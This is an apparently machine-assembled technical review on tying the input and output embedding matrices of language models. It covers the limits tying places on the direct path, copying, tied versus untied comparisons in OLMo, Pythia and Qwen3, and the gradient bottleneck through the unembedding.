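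Janati and colleagues' result also depends on the architecture and on how the loss is calculated. Correcting a small numerical error in the loss calculation kept training and test accuracy from collapsing together in all five networks through step 100,000, without any freezing. In networks with RMSNorm but no gains, failures still occurred after this correction, and they came from changes to the embeddings instead of the unembedding. Freezing began only after the networks had generalized, so it shows how a learned solution can be preserved but provides little evidence about why the networks learned that solution.

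### Compact circles and eighty dimensions

Baek and colleagues found that compact embeddings and fast generalization appeared together in their harmonic MLPs, and they attribute both to harmonic loss having a finite point of convergence. The two did not appear together in Hampton and colleagues' networks. In a separate set of 20 runs, Hampton's group measured the effective dimension of the token embeddings, which is close to 1 when one direction holds nearly all the variance and rises as the variance spreads out. Both the baseline and the full spherical configuration started near 72. After 50,000 epochs, the average had fallen to 22.9 for the baseline and risen to 80.2 for the spherical networks. All ten spherical networks had generalized by then, compared with two of the ten baselines.

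Similarly, the five strongest frequencies held 48.8% of the variance in the baseline embeddings but 15.8% in the spherical ones. An even spread over all 56 frequencies would give any five about 9%. The spherical embeddings started with sines and cosines at five chosen frequencies, and those five still held 14.9% of the variance. Much of their visible structure may therefore be left over from the start.

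Compact embeddings are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fast generalization. But the wide spread of the spherical networks' embeddings does not show that these networks use many frequencies. They had no weight decay, so random components of the initial embeddings could remain without affecting the answers. Baek and colleagues used weight decay and an additional penalty on the embeddings, both of which shrink unused components. Their embeddings also had only 16 dimensions, so an effective dimension of 80 was impossible.

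The readouts could also contribute to the difference. With a cosine readout at a scale of 10, a single circle can reach a probability of only 0.07, which favours more frequencies, whereas with a harmonic readout it can reach any probability below 1. The projected networks trained with weight decay in the factorial study could help separate the explanations, because they generalized just as quickly and weight decay should have shrunk any leftover noise. If their embeddings are compact, the 80 dimensions probably come from the missing weight decay. If their embeddings are still spread over many frequencies, the readout is a more likely cause.

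Even a real spread of frequencies would not establish that a network had learned a different algorithm, because the choice of optimizer can also produce such a spread. In Janati and colleagues' matched runs with the same linear readout, the final hidden states used an effective 326 pairs of frequency components with Muon and 5 with AdamW. Both kinds of network solved the task.

The best evidence that a readout changes what a network learns comes from the harmonic MLPs. Baek and colleagues compared the same architecture on the same tasks with and without the harmonic readout, and the embeddings changed from irregular arrangements to a single circle, a grid or a tree. On modular addition, the network uses one frequency instead of several, which changes its intermediate variables. The algorithm is therefore different if we define it by those variables. Under McCracken and colleagues' more abstract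 description, both versions would still narrow down the answer by its position on circles. To show that the steps between the embeddings and the output also changed, someone would have to remove or alter individual components inside the harmonic networks.

Fixing lengths greatly changes training time, but there is weaker evidence that it changes the algorithm. In Yildirim's frequency test, fast and slow networks had similar output circles. The differences in MLP activations could reflect a change in the algorithm, but no experiment has yet identified one.

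## What sharing one matrix for input and output rules out

Fixing or rescaling the output vectors is mostly done in experiments, but developers of language models routinely constrain the readout by tying it to the embedding, so that both use the same matrix. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium-sized models that do this. Training can place a tied model's token vectors anywhere, but each vector is used both to represent its token as input and to score that token as output. On the direct path, this makes some mappings from the current token to the next one impossible.

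### A symmetric table of scores

Let e_t be the embedding of token t. Leaving normalization aside for now, the direct path gives token y the logit

M_ty = e_t · u_y

when the current token is t. If W_E and W_U both have one row per token, the whole table M is W_E times the transpose of W_U. In a tied model e_t equals u_t, which gives M two properties. It is symmetric, so "States" scores as highly after "United" as "United" does after "States". It is also positive semidefinite, which means that for any choice of numbers c_t, one per token,

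Σ c_t c_y M_ty = |Σ c_t u_t|² ≥ 0.

As Elhage and colleagues explain, a transformer with no layers does best when this table approximates the log-probability of each token given the one before it. Those probabilities depend heavily on word order, so a tied model with no layers cannot reproduce them, even with output biases b_y. In a long text sampled from such a model, token t occurs in proportion to exp(b_t) · Z_t, where Z_t is the softmax denominator after t. The probability of y after t is exp(M_ty + b_y)/Z_t, so the pair "t y" occurs in proportion to exp(b_t + M_ty + b_y). Exchanging t and y leaves this number unchanged, so the model would write "States United" as often as "United States".

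### No swaps and no cycles

Symmetry alone would still allow a model to swap two tokens, always predicting B after A and A after B. Positive semidefiniteness rules this out. The swap requires M_AB > M_AA and M_BA > M_BB, and adding the two gives 2M_AB > M_AA + M_BB. But

M_AA + M_BB − 2M_AB = |u_A − u_B|²,

which is never negative.

A tied direct path cannot perform longer cycles either. If it ranks some other token y first after t, then u_t · u_y > |u_t|². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u_t · u_y is at most |u_t| |u_y|, so u_y must be longer than u_t. Following the top prediction from token to token therefore leads to a longer vector at each step, until it reaches a token that predicts itself. Any permutation other than the identity contains a cycle of two or more tokens, and lengths cannot keep increasing around a cycle, so the identity is the only permutation a tied direct path can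 perform.

The model can still make one-way predictions, but it then repeats the predicted word. If "United" is at (1, 0) and "States" is at (2, 1), "States" scores 2 after "United", while "United" scores 1. After "States", however, "States" scores 5 and "United" scores 2, so the model keeps predicting "States".

An untied model has no such limit. For any distinct embeddings of equal length and any permutation π, it can set u_π(t) = e_t, which makes each token's embedding the output vector of its intended successor. That successor then scores highest after t because the vectors have equal length. Two dimensions are enough if the tokens lie on a circle. An untied direct path could count around that circle by using the embedding shifted by one step as its unembedding.

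### Biases and normalization

Output biases do not rescue the tied model. To perform π, the direct path would need

M_t,π(t) + b_π(t) > M_tt + b_t

for every token that π moves. Summed over those tokens, the two sides contain the same biases in a different order, so the biases cancel. The remaining inequality is false, because Σ M_tt − Σ M_t,π(t) is half the sum of |u_t − u_π(t)|².

RMSNorm with positive gains does not help either. Without biases, its division scales every logit by the same positive factor, so the ranking of tokens stays the same. The gains give each coordinate a positive weight in the inner product. Multiplying each coordinate of the token vectors by the square root of its gain has the same effect, so the argument about lengths applies to the rescaled vectors.

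The two results do not combine, though. With both output biases and unequal gains, a swap is possible by a narrow margin. For example, if A is (1, 0) and B is (2, 1), with gains of 1 and 0.01 and a bias of 1.34 on A, then B ranks first after A, and A ranks first after B.

LayerNorm with unequal gains allows a swap even without biases, because it subtracts the mean from the hidden state but not from the output vectors. For example, if A is (1, −1), B is (4, 6) and the gains are 3 and 1, the hidden state after A is (3, −1). The logits are then 4 for A and 6 for B, so the model predicts B. After B, the hidden state is (−3, 1) and the logits are −4 for A and −6 for B, so the model predicts A. The impossibility result therefore does not strictly cover GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, but it does cover tied models with RMSNorm, positive gains and no output biases.

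### What the layers have to add

These restrictions apply only to the direct path. Inan and colleagues' argument about absorbing a matrix into the network still applies. If the tokens lie on a circle, a layer that rotates the residual stream by one step restores the ability to count.

The layers of a tied model therefore have to produce the predictions for word pairs that occur in only one order, and they have to outweigh the current token's high score for itself. Suppose the vectors for t and y have equal length. The smallest addition to the stream that gives y the same score as t moves the stream from u_t to the midpoint between the two vectors. The layers have to move it further to make y clearly more likely than t.

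Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this kind of cancellation. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and reverse the sign of much of what they read, and some MLP neurons write roughly the opposite of their input. They suggested these components free up space in the residual stream for other information. Lowering the current token's logit could be a side effect.

When the input and output matrices are separate, the direct path can store word pairs, which can change the MLP's role. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examined a one-layer model whose MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, which makes the interactions between tokens easy to read from the weights. The embeddings generally held the clearest word pairs, while the MLP mostly adjusted pairs to their context. A tied direct path cannot store one-way pairs as cleanly, so we might expect the first MLP layer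 of a tied model to store more of them.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, provide evidence on where larger models compute bigram predictions. They searched GPT-2 and Pythia for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone, with all other weights in the layers set to zero. They left the embeddings, the unembeddings and the normalization intact, so the selected weights are what the layers add to the direct path. About 10 million weights were enough in models of every size they tested. In every model, the losses of the best such subnetwork had a correlation of at least 0.96 with those of true bigram statistics. The first MLP layer contained more of these weights than any other part of the network.

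The first layer also changes what the stream represents. Chang and Bergen fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the final layer's, and measured how far the map rotates a typical direction. In GPT-2 large, which is tied, the first layer reduced this rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees and increased the rotation back to the input embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees. Most of the movement away from the current token therefore happens in the first layer, as expected from the argument about tying.

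But Pythia, which is untied, also concentrates its word-pair weights in the first MLP layer, and the bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M reproduces the first-layer rotation, from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. In Pythia 1B, the concentration appears even when Chang and Bergen search a randomly initialized network. The tied models also did not need noticeably more weights for the task. Tying may make this early conversion necessary, but untied models perform it too, so finding it in GPT-2 is weak evidence that tying caused it. A better test would train two models that differ only in tying and track the current token's logit after every layer.

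### Copying a token the model has never produced

Tying makes repetition easy for the same reason that it makes swapping hard. Elhage and colleagues measure how far an attention head copies by following its path from the embedding to the unembedding, which gives a token-to-token table like M, and examining the table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain combinations of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that a combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were significantly copying, although they warn that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. A tied direct path has no negative eigenvalues, and it can't lower any token's own logit because its diagonal entries |u_t|² are never negative.

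An attention head in a tied model can copy every token the same way, by multiplying the vector it reads by a positive number b. The token it attends to, whose vector is u_t, then gets the logit b|u_t|². Suppose the model has 1,024 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, with random vectors of length about 1. A token's inner product with itself is then about 1, and its inner products with the others are typically about 0.03 in size. With b = 20, the copied token gets a probability of about 0.9999. This works equally well for a token that never appeared in training, because the head doesn't need to have learned anything about that token.

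An untied model cannot learn to copy tokens that never occur in its training data. Suppose there are n such tokens, and the embedding and unembedding matrices start with independent random entries. Training never uses the embeddings of these tokens. Swapping the embeddings of two of them, D and E, before training would give an equally likely starting point, and everything else would train in the same way. Averaged over random starts, the model is therefore as likely to output D when it reads E as when it reads D, and its average chance of copying an unseen token correctly is at most 1/n. In a tied model, swapping two embeddings also swaps the output vectors, so this argument does not rule out copying.

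Even with tying, training may fail to find the rule. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that reads one symbol and must output the same symbol. The network is trained on pairs such as (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), and is tested on a symbol D that never appears in training. It is tied and consists only of attention heads, without the usual skip connection. Because the input is a single symbol, each head attends fully to it, so the layer reduces to one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding.

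The theorem describes the start of training in the limit of infinite width. For learning rates that keep the initial fall in training loss bounded, the test loss on D does not fall. This is because early training on A changes the matrix only along the direction of A's vector, and in high dimensions, D's vector is nearly perpendicular to those of A, B and C. The network learns to copy each training symbol separately. In the experiments, the network got worse at copying unseen symbols as the embedding dimension grew.

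The remedy was to give each head one trainable number b and add b times the identity to the product of the head's value and output matrices. Any example of copying then pushes b upwards, which helps the network copy every symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning rates, the test loss on D then falls at a rate that does not vanish as the network grows. The original network could already represent the copying solution, since its matrix could have been the identity, but the extra parameter made that solution easier for gradient descent to reach.

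The failure should not carry over directly to an ordinary tied transformer asked to repeat the current token, because its skip connection already supplies the identity map. Copying an earlier token is harder because the skip connection carries only the vector at the current position. An attention head has to bring the earlier token forward and preserve which token it is, as induction heads do. The added term b does this, because the head's attention determines which token it copies.

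Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on the Wikitext-103 dataset and found that adding identity terms lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.83 to 16.40. On the smaller Wikitext-2, perplexity fell from 64.00 to 60.46. The change added only 288 parameters, but half of them affected where heads attend, so better copying may account for only part of the gain.

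### Feeding hidden states back as inputs

In some reasoning methods, the model feeds its last-layer hidden state back as the next input instead of choosing a token, and does this for a fixed number of positions before it writes an answer. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, argue that this works better when the input and output matrices are tied. Greedy decoding replaces the hidden state h with the embedding of the top-scoring token. In a tied model, they describe this as moving h to the nearest token vector. If h is already close to a token vector, feeding it back directly gives the next step almost the same input as greedy decoding would.

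Describing decoding as a nearest-neighbour search is exact only when all token vectors have the same length. Like the distance readout, a nearest-neighbour search penalizes long token vectors, so if lengths vary, the nearest token may not have the highest inner product. The token with the highest cosine similarity may not have it either. Suppose that h is (1, 0) and two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 3). The first vector is identical to h, but its logit is only 1, and the second token's logit is 3. Decoding would therefore replace h with the second vector, which is more than three units away.

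The lengths of token vectors vary in trained models. Lopardo and colleagues found that in a tied OLMo-1B model early in training, vector length increases with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a text sample, then declines for the most common tokens. Decoding therefore resembles a nearest-neighbour search most closely when it compares tokens whose vectors have similar lengths.

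Chang and colleagues report an accuracy ratio of 2.97 for tied models and 1.15 for untied ones. This fits their explanation that closeness to token vectors causes the difference, but does not show that it is right. The hidden states they fed back also had a limited effect on the answers, since removing all of them changed the answer in 10.7% of cases. If the explanation is right, tied models should do worse when their fed-back states lie far from every token vector, and equalizing the lengths of the token vectors should improve the approximation.

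An untied model is at a disadvantage when its final hidden states are fed back as input, because its layers normally receive embeddings, while those states are suited to the separate unembedding vectors. Training on fed-back states could teach the layers to accept them, and a learned matrix between output and input could convert them. Tying gives input and output the same vectors from the start, but it does not guarantee that intermediate results will lie near any of them.

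### What tying assumes about words

A token's input vector affects the model's later predictions, and its output vector affects when the model predicts that token. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, define a kind of equivalence for each role. Two tokens are semantically equivalent if exchanging them in any context leaves the model's other predictions unchanged. They are conditionally equivalent if they are equally likely to appear in every context. The distributional hypothesis in linguistics holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. In the strict form used here, the two kinds of equivalence coincide.

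They prove that if a model predicts perfectly and two tokens A and B are always equally likely, then h · (u_A − u_B) = 0 for every hidden state h, where u_A and u_B are the tokens' output vectors. If the hidden states span the whole space, u_A and u_B must be identical.

The theorem about input vectors is much weaker than the paper's summary of it. For a simplified attention layer, it limits the distance between the embeddings of two semantically equivalent tokens to twice the norm of a matrix that contains one of those embeddings and its context. With the usual matrix norms, that limit holds for any two tokens, because two vectors cannot be further apart than the sum of their lengths. So the theorem gives no reason to expect semantically equivalent tokens to have similar embeddings. That claim rests on intuition and the paper's experiment.

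The experiment used strings of seven binary digits, followed by a marker showing whether their sum was even or odd. A one-layer transformer had to fill in a hidden digit. Each digit had two interchangeable symbols. The symbols 1A and 1B were equally common, but 0B was nine times as common as 0A. In the untied model, the input vectors of both pairs moved closer together, while only 1A and 1B ended up with nearly identical output vectors. In the tied model, 1A and 1B converged faster, but the distance between 0A and 0B fluctuated, and accuracy was slightly lower.

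Sharing a vector creates a conflict for 0A and 0B, but this one is easy to resolve. Whenever the digit is 0, the model should give 0B a logit that is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than 0A's. An output bias could supply this constant difference while the two vectors remained identical. A model with more than the four dimensions used here could also store the difference along a direction that the earlier layers ignore.

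Biases are not enough when the preference between two words depends on context. "Colour" and "color" have almost the same effect on what comes next, but which one a model should predict depends on whether the text uses British or American spelling. A tied model needs different vectors for the two words, and its layers have to process those vectors in mostly the same way. Bertolotti and Cazzola advise tying only when the distributional hypothesis holds. This advice is stricter than their evidence supports, because a network with enough capacity can separate the input and output roles in its layers.

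The recurrent models in *Reusing Weights in Subword-aware Neural Language Models* (2018) built word vectors from smaller units and passed them through two further layers. When the input and output sides shared the first of these layers, the models always performed better if each side had its own second layer than if the sides shared that one too. Separate second layers let the two sides use slightly different vectors for the same word while still sharing most of their parameters.

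## Tied and untied language models compared

Training could fit a tied model's shared vectors to their input role, their output role or a compromise between the two. To find out which happens in practice, Lopardo and colleagues compared the shared matrix of tied models with the two separate matrices of similar untied ones. They used three pairs of public models:

- Two versions of OLMo-1B, one tied (February 2024) and one untied (July 2024). They have the same core architecture but learned from different versions of the training data.
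- GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is untied. Both learned from the same dataset, the Pile.
- Qwen3-4B, which is tied, and Qwen3-8B, which is untied.

### Which role shapes the shared matrix

Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the cosine similarity between a token's vectors in two of them is close to zero even if the models are very similar. Lopardo and colleagues therefore searched for the map that best aligns one matrix with another. They first allowed only rotations and reflections, then any linear map. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the other matrix.

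| Matrices compared | OLMo, rotation | OLMo, linear map | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the tied matrix resembles the untied output matrix more than the untied input matrix, though it has some similarity to both. A linear map can produce some similarity by chance, but with Pythia's 2,560 dimensions and the roughly 37,000 tokens it shares with GPT-Neo, two random matrices would score only about 0.26.

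The Qwen3 models have different dimensions, so Lopardo and colleagues instead counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours in one matrix were also among its ten nearest in the other. The tied Qwen3 matrix shared 71% of these neighbours with the untied output matrix and 37% with the untied input matrix. The figures were much closer for GPT-Neo and Pythia, where the tied matrix shared 41% with the output matrix and 37% with the input matrix. Pythia's two matrices shared 61% with each other, so in this pair the differences between the models mattered more than the difference between input and output roles.

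The change in training data between the two OLMo models is unlikely to explain the result. Both untied matrices come from the same run, so different data should make both less similar to the tied matrix. The slow change of the untied input matrix is a more serious complication. After 20,000 steps, its vectors had an average cosine of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix. No other matrix can match those random values, so they could account for part of the gap. This matters less in models that train for longer. At the end of Pythia-1B's training, the corresponding averages were 0.32 for the input matrix and 0.21 for the output matrix.

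### Where the training signal comes from

A tied matrix receives one gradient directly from the output scores and another that passes back through every layer to the input. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded both gradients for the first 1,000 steps. The output gradient accounted for about 70% of the sum of the two gradients' lengths. If the two were perpendicular, the combined gradient would point about 23 degrees away from the output gradient.

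Separate matrices show a similar imbalance. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found that the output matrix of Pythia-160M ended training 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the input matrix. An input vector gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text, while every output vector gets one at every step. This difference may not explain the imbalance, because the ratio was about three for common and rare tokens alike. Pythia also trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so even a one-in-a-million token appears about twice per step on average.

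The two Pythia matrices also became more alike during training, then less alike. Saldaña Ulloa measured their similarity with a score from 0 to 1 that compares the relations among tokens and ignores rotation. The score rose from 0.015 at the start to 0.494 at step 4,000, then fell to 0.210 by the end of training.

To test whether the imbalance makes the shared matrix resemble an output matrix, Lopardo and colleagues trained a second tied OLMo-1B with the input gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they close only an eighth of the gap between the two similarities. Multiplying the input gradient by five would change a 70:30 split between output and input gradients to about 32:68. If gradient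 size alone determined which matrix the shared one resembles, it should have become more similar to the input matrix than to the output matrix.

The effect may look small because the untied input matrix was still close to its random starting values at that point, so no tied matrix could resemble it closely. The output role might also constrain the vectors more tightly, regardless of the balance of gradients. With one run per setting, the experiment supports gradient imbalance as a cause but does not show that it is the main one. With the change, perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened from 35.71 to 36.64, and results on eight other tests were mixed.

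### What the early layers start from

If training fits the shared matrix mainly to the output, the first layers may receive less useful input vectors. Lopardo and colleagues looked for signs of this with the tuned lens, which they fitted to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. They measured the remaining difference as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in bits, which is zero when the two predictions are identical.

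Before the first layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied one. It was about 17 bits in the tied GPT-Neo and 7 in the untied Pythia, and 25 in the tied Qwen3-4B and 12 in the untied Qwen3-8B. In the last two pairs, the tied and untied models' readings began to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less effectively and leave more work for later layers, though they acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

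The tied models' readings of 17 and 25 bits are too high for well-fitted lenses, so their lenses had not finished learning. Even a lens that gives every token the same probability has a divergence of at most log₂ V bits for a vocabulary of V tokens, measured in the usual direction from the final prediction to the lens's. This limit is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and about 17.2 for Qwen3.

Both lenses in a pair trained for the same number of steps, so part of the gap may come from how much worse one lens's predictions were at the start. A tuned lens normally starts as the logit lens, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. At the input of a tied model, this gives a high score to the current token, which is rarely the next one. In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the lens starts without this preference. Training the lenses until they stop improving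 would show how much of the gap remains.

The data versions matter more here than in the matrix comparison because the two OLMo measurements come from different runs. The two Qwen3 models also differ in size. The evidence that early layers have a worse starting point in tied models is therefore weaker than the evidence that the shared matrix resembles an output matrix.

### Whether the algorithm changes

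A tied model with a worse starting point could still use the same algorithm as an untied one, by converting its token vectors in the first layer and then following the same steps. Lopardo and colleagues did not compare circuits, and no published study appears to have compared the attention heads and neurons that perform a particular task in two models that differ only in tying.

The closest evidence concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Saldaña Ulloa tested eight small models and found these heads in all of them, including tied models from the GPT-2 and OPT families and untied Pythia models. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

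Removing the best head significantly reduced copying in the tied OPT-125M and in the untied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but had little effect in the GPT-2 models. Tying alone does not explain this difference, since OPT and GPT-2 are both tied. The families also differ in training data, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect of tying.

### How much token vectors overlap

Guha compared each token's input vector with its own output vector in several untied models and found them largely perpendicular. *LatentLens* (2026) also reports an average cosine near zero. The two matrices can still be related, because the layers between them can change coordinates. In the untied OLMo-1B, the average cosine rose from 0.012 to 0.440 after the best rotation. But the matrices are not simple transformations of each other, since a substantial error remained in every untied model when *LatentLens*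 used a single linear map to reconstruct the input matrix from the output matrix.

Guha also measured how much different tokens overlap within the input matrix, using ε, the average cosine over pairs of tokens plus two standard deviations. Dozens of models fell into two groups, one with ε above 0.2 and one with ε below about 0.1. Nearly all the models in the high-overlap group were tied.

| Model | Matrices | Dimensions | ε |
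|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Tied | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Untied | 2,048 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tied | 3,072 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untied | 4,096 | 0.055 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Tied | 1,152 | 0.202 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tied | 5,376 | 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Untied | 2,880 | 0.230 |

Having fewer dimensions does not explain the high overlap in Qwen3 4B, because Qwen3 30B-A3B has even fewer. But tying does not fully explain the two groups either. Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B are tied but have low overlap, while both GPT-OSS models are untied but have high overlap. Guha leaves the cause open.

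Part of the explanation may be a common vector added to every token's vector. It leaves a readout's probabilities unchanged but can make every pair of tokens look similar. Guha's measure includes this effect, and the average cosine in the high-overlap group is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. GPT-OSS 120B may be an extreme case. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that the model's input vectors were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next model in a set of six, meaning they point much more strongly in a few common directions.

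*Kronecker Embeddings* subtracted the average vector before finding each word's nearest neighbours. In both tied and untied models, the neighbours were mostly the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, such as "run" and "Run". Recalculating ε after the same subtraction would show whether tokens are really less distinct in tied models or mostly have a larger shared vector.

### Whether untying improves predictions

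An untied model can represent everything a tied one can, because training could make its two matrices identical. If an untied model of the same width and depth predicts worse, the cause must be its training.

Tying lowered perplexity in the recurrent networks of Press and Wolf. In 2020, Chung and colleagues found a small advantage for untying in multilingual models similar to BERT. Untying raised the average score on the XTREME benchmark from 62.3 to 62.7, as Lopardo and colleagues report, with three of the five tasks improving and two getting slightly worse. The untied model had 269 million parameters during pretraining and the tied one had 177 million, but both had 177 million during fine-tuning.

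Recent controlled experiments on small models that predict the next token slightly favour tying. *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) compared a tied model of about 407 million parameters with an untied one of 611 million that had the same layers. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the tied model's loss was 2.784 nats and the untied model's was 2.801, which makes the untied model's perplexity about 1.7% higher. The gap had been 0.178 nats after 0.26 billion tokens, so the untied model was still catching up.

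Luo, Cai and colleagues found smaller differences in *Onóna* (2026). Untying raised the loss by 0.009 nats in a model of 142 million parameters and by 0.003 in one of 330 million. Two tied runs of the smaller model with different seeds ended with losses 0.008 nats apart, so the 0.009 difference may be little more than noise.

Another experiment suggests that how a model stores its input and output matrices matters, as well as whether they differ. The model learned two tables, A and B, and used their average as the input matrix and A as the output matrix. This covers the same functions as ordinary untying, because a suitable B can turn the average into any input matrix. But its loss was 0.007 nats lower than the tied model's, while ordinary untying in the same group of runs ended 0.006 nats higher than the tied model's. In the averaged version, updates to A from its use as the output matrix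 also change the input matrix, and B can adjust the result.

The comparison used one seed, and the averaged input vectors also started out shorter. If the result holds up, it is a clear example of training reaching different solutions even though the same set of functions was available.

Other designs separate the input and output roles without learning a full input table. Batley and Saha replaced the table with a small learned function that shares parameters between tokens, and kept a separate output matrix. This lowered the loss to 2.724 nats with almost the same number of parameters as the tied model. At 124 million parameters, *Kronecker Embeddings* used fixed input codes based on spelling, followed by a learned projection. The final loss was 0.083 nats below that of a tied baseline, averaged over three seeds, but the model had more trainable parameters than the baseline because its output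 head was separate.

These results suggest that separate roles can help, but that a full input table is hard to learn from limited text. Batley and Saha's largest gains were on rare tokens. A token that occurs once in every ten million appears about 840 times in their 8.4 billion training tokens. It would appear about 1.5 million times in the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3, which is untied. Ordinary untying could therefore do better in large training runs than in these experiments, but confirming this would require a matched comparison at that scale.

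### What developers choose

The embedding and unembedding matrices hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but about 1% in Llama 3.1 405B. Lopardo and colleagues recommend keeping the two matrices separate when the parameter budget allows, and consider the savings from tying mostly gone above a billion parameters.

That threshold is too low for models with large vocabularies. In the Qwen3.5 family, Qwen ties the 4-billion-parameter model. Its shared matrix has 248,320 rows and 2,560 columns, which is 636 million parameters, or about 16% of the model. Qwen's description of the 9-billion-parameter model does not list its output as tied. A separate output matrix for that model, with 4,096 columns, would have about a billion parameters, or 11% of the total.

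Qwen3 switches from tied to separate matrices at a similar size. OLMo moved from a tied 1B model in early 2024 to separate matrices at every size in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

Gemma uses tied matrices at all sizes. Partly for this reason, *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) suggests that tied models may become more common, although Lopardo and colleagues say untying is more common at multi-billion-parameter scale. Developers also consider memory and parameter budgets when choosing between the two, so their choices are poor evidence about which design learns better internal computations.

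## Whether the output layer limits what training can find

In small experiments, untied models often predicted slightly worse than tied ones, which suggests that training can miss solutions a readout allows. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi argue that the unembedding is a cause of such failures. The training signal for every layer must pass back through the unembedding, which compresses it from tens of thousands of logits to at most a few thousand hidden coordinates. They call this compression the gradient bottleneck.

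### What reaches the hidden state

As in modular addition, the gradient for the hidden state is a weighted sum of output vectors. The weight g_y for each token y is its probability, minus 1 if y is the token that actually came next. These V weights form a vector g, which is also the gradient for the logits. The hidden state's gradient is W_Uᵀ g, which has only d numbers, one per hidden dimension. Any part of g perpendicular to every column of W_U contributes nothing to the hidden state's gradient.

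For example, suppose the hidden state in the toy model with four tokens and two dimensions is again (1.4, 0.2), and the correct next token is "mat", which has the vector (0, 0) and a probability of 0.142. The table splits g into the part that affects the hidden state's gradient and the part that does not. The last two rows show how the logits start to change, per unit of learning rate, when gradient descent moves only the hidden state or only the unembedding.

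| | "the" | "cat" | "sat" | "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient g | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.706 | −0.858 |
| Part that reaches the hidden state | −0.251 | −0.169 | 0.420 | 0 |
| Part that does not | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | −0.858 |
| Logit change from moving the hidden state | 0.67 | 0.59 | −1.26 | 0 |
| Logit change from moving the unembedding | −0.07 | −0.23 | −1.41 | 1.72 |

If the logits could change freely, the fastest way to lower the loss would be to raise "mat" and lower the other three. Moving the hidden state cannot raise "mat", and it raises the wrong tokens "the" and "cat", but it still lowers the loss because it lowers "sat" so much. W_Uᵀ g is the exact gradient, so no other small movement of the same length would lower the loss faster. The missing part of g is the change to the logits that two hidden coordinates cannot produce.

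The unembedding's own update has no such gap on a single example. It changes each row u_y by an amount proportional to g_y h, so the logits move exactly against g. With many contexts, a gap does appear, because they all share one unembedding. The logits form a table with one row per context and one column per token. To first order, updating the unembedding changes this table by a matrix of rank at most d, and updating the hidden states adds another of rank at most d, so the total change has rank at most 2d.

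Godey and Artzi prove that the ideal change usually has a much higher rank. They consider contexts with only one observed continuation. For example, "down to" might always be followed by "earth". In the row for such a context, g is negative for the observed token and positive for every other token. Such rows are linearly independent if their continuations differ, except that one row is redundant if the continuations cover the whole vocabulary. The rank of the ideal change is therefore at least the number of distinct tokens that occur as a sole continuation, or V − 1 if that is smaller. A more elaborate output function does not avoid the limit, because the gradient for the d hidden numbers has only d entries however the model computes its logits from them.

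### How much of the gradient gets through

A high rank need not matter if most of the gradient lies in a few directions. Godey and Artzi therefore measured directly how much of the gradient is lost, using 10,000 web documents and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. The part of g that never reaches the hidden state had 95 to 99% of g's length. This percentage stayed nearly constant throughout training in OLMo 2 1B.

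A loss of 95 to 99% of the length of g leaves 14 to 31% of it, not 1 to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g. In the toy example, the missing part has 89% of the length of g and the surviving part has 46%. The range of 14 to 31% agrees with the cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi found between g and its surviving part.

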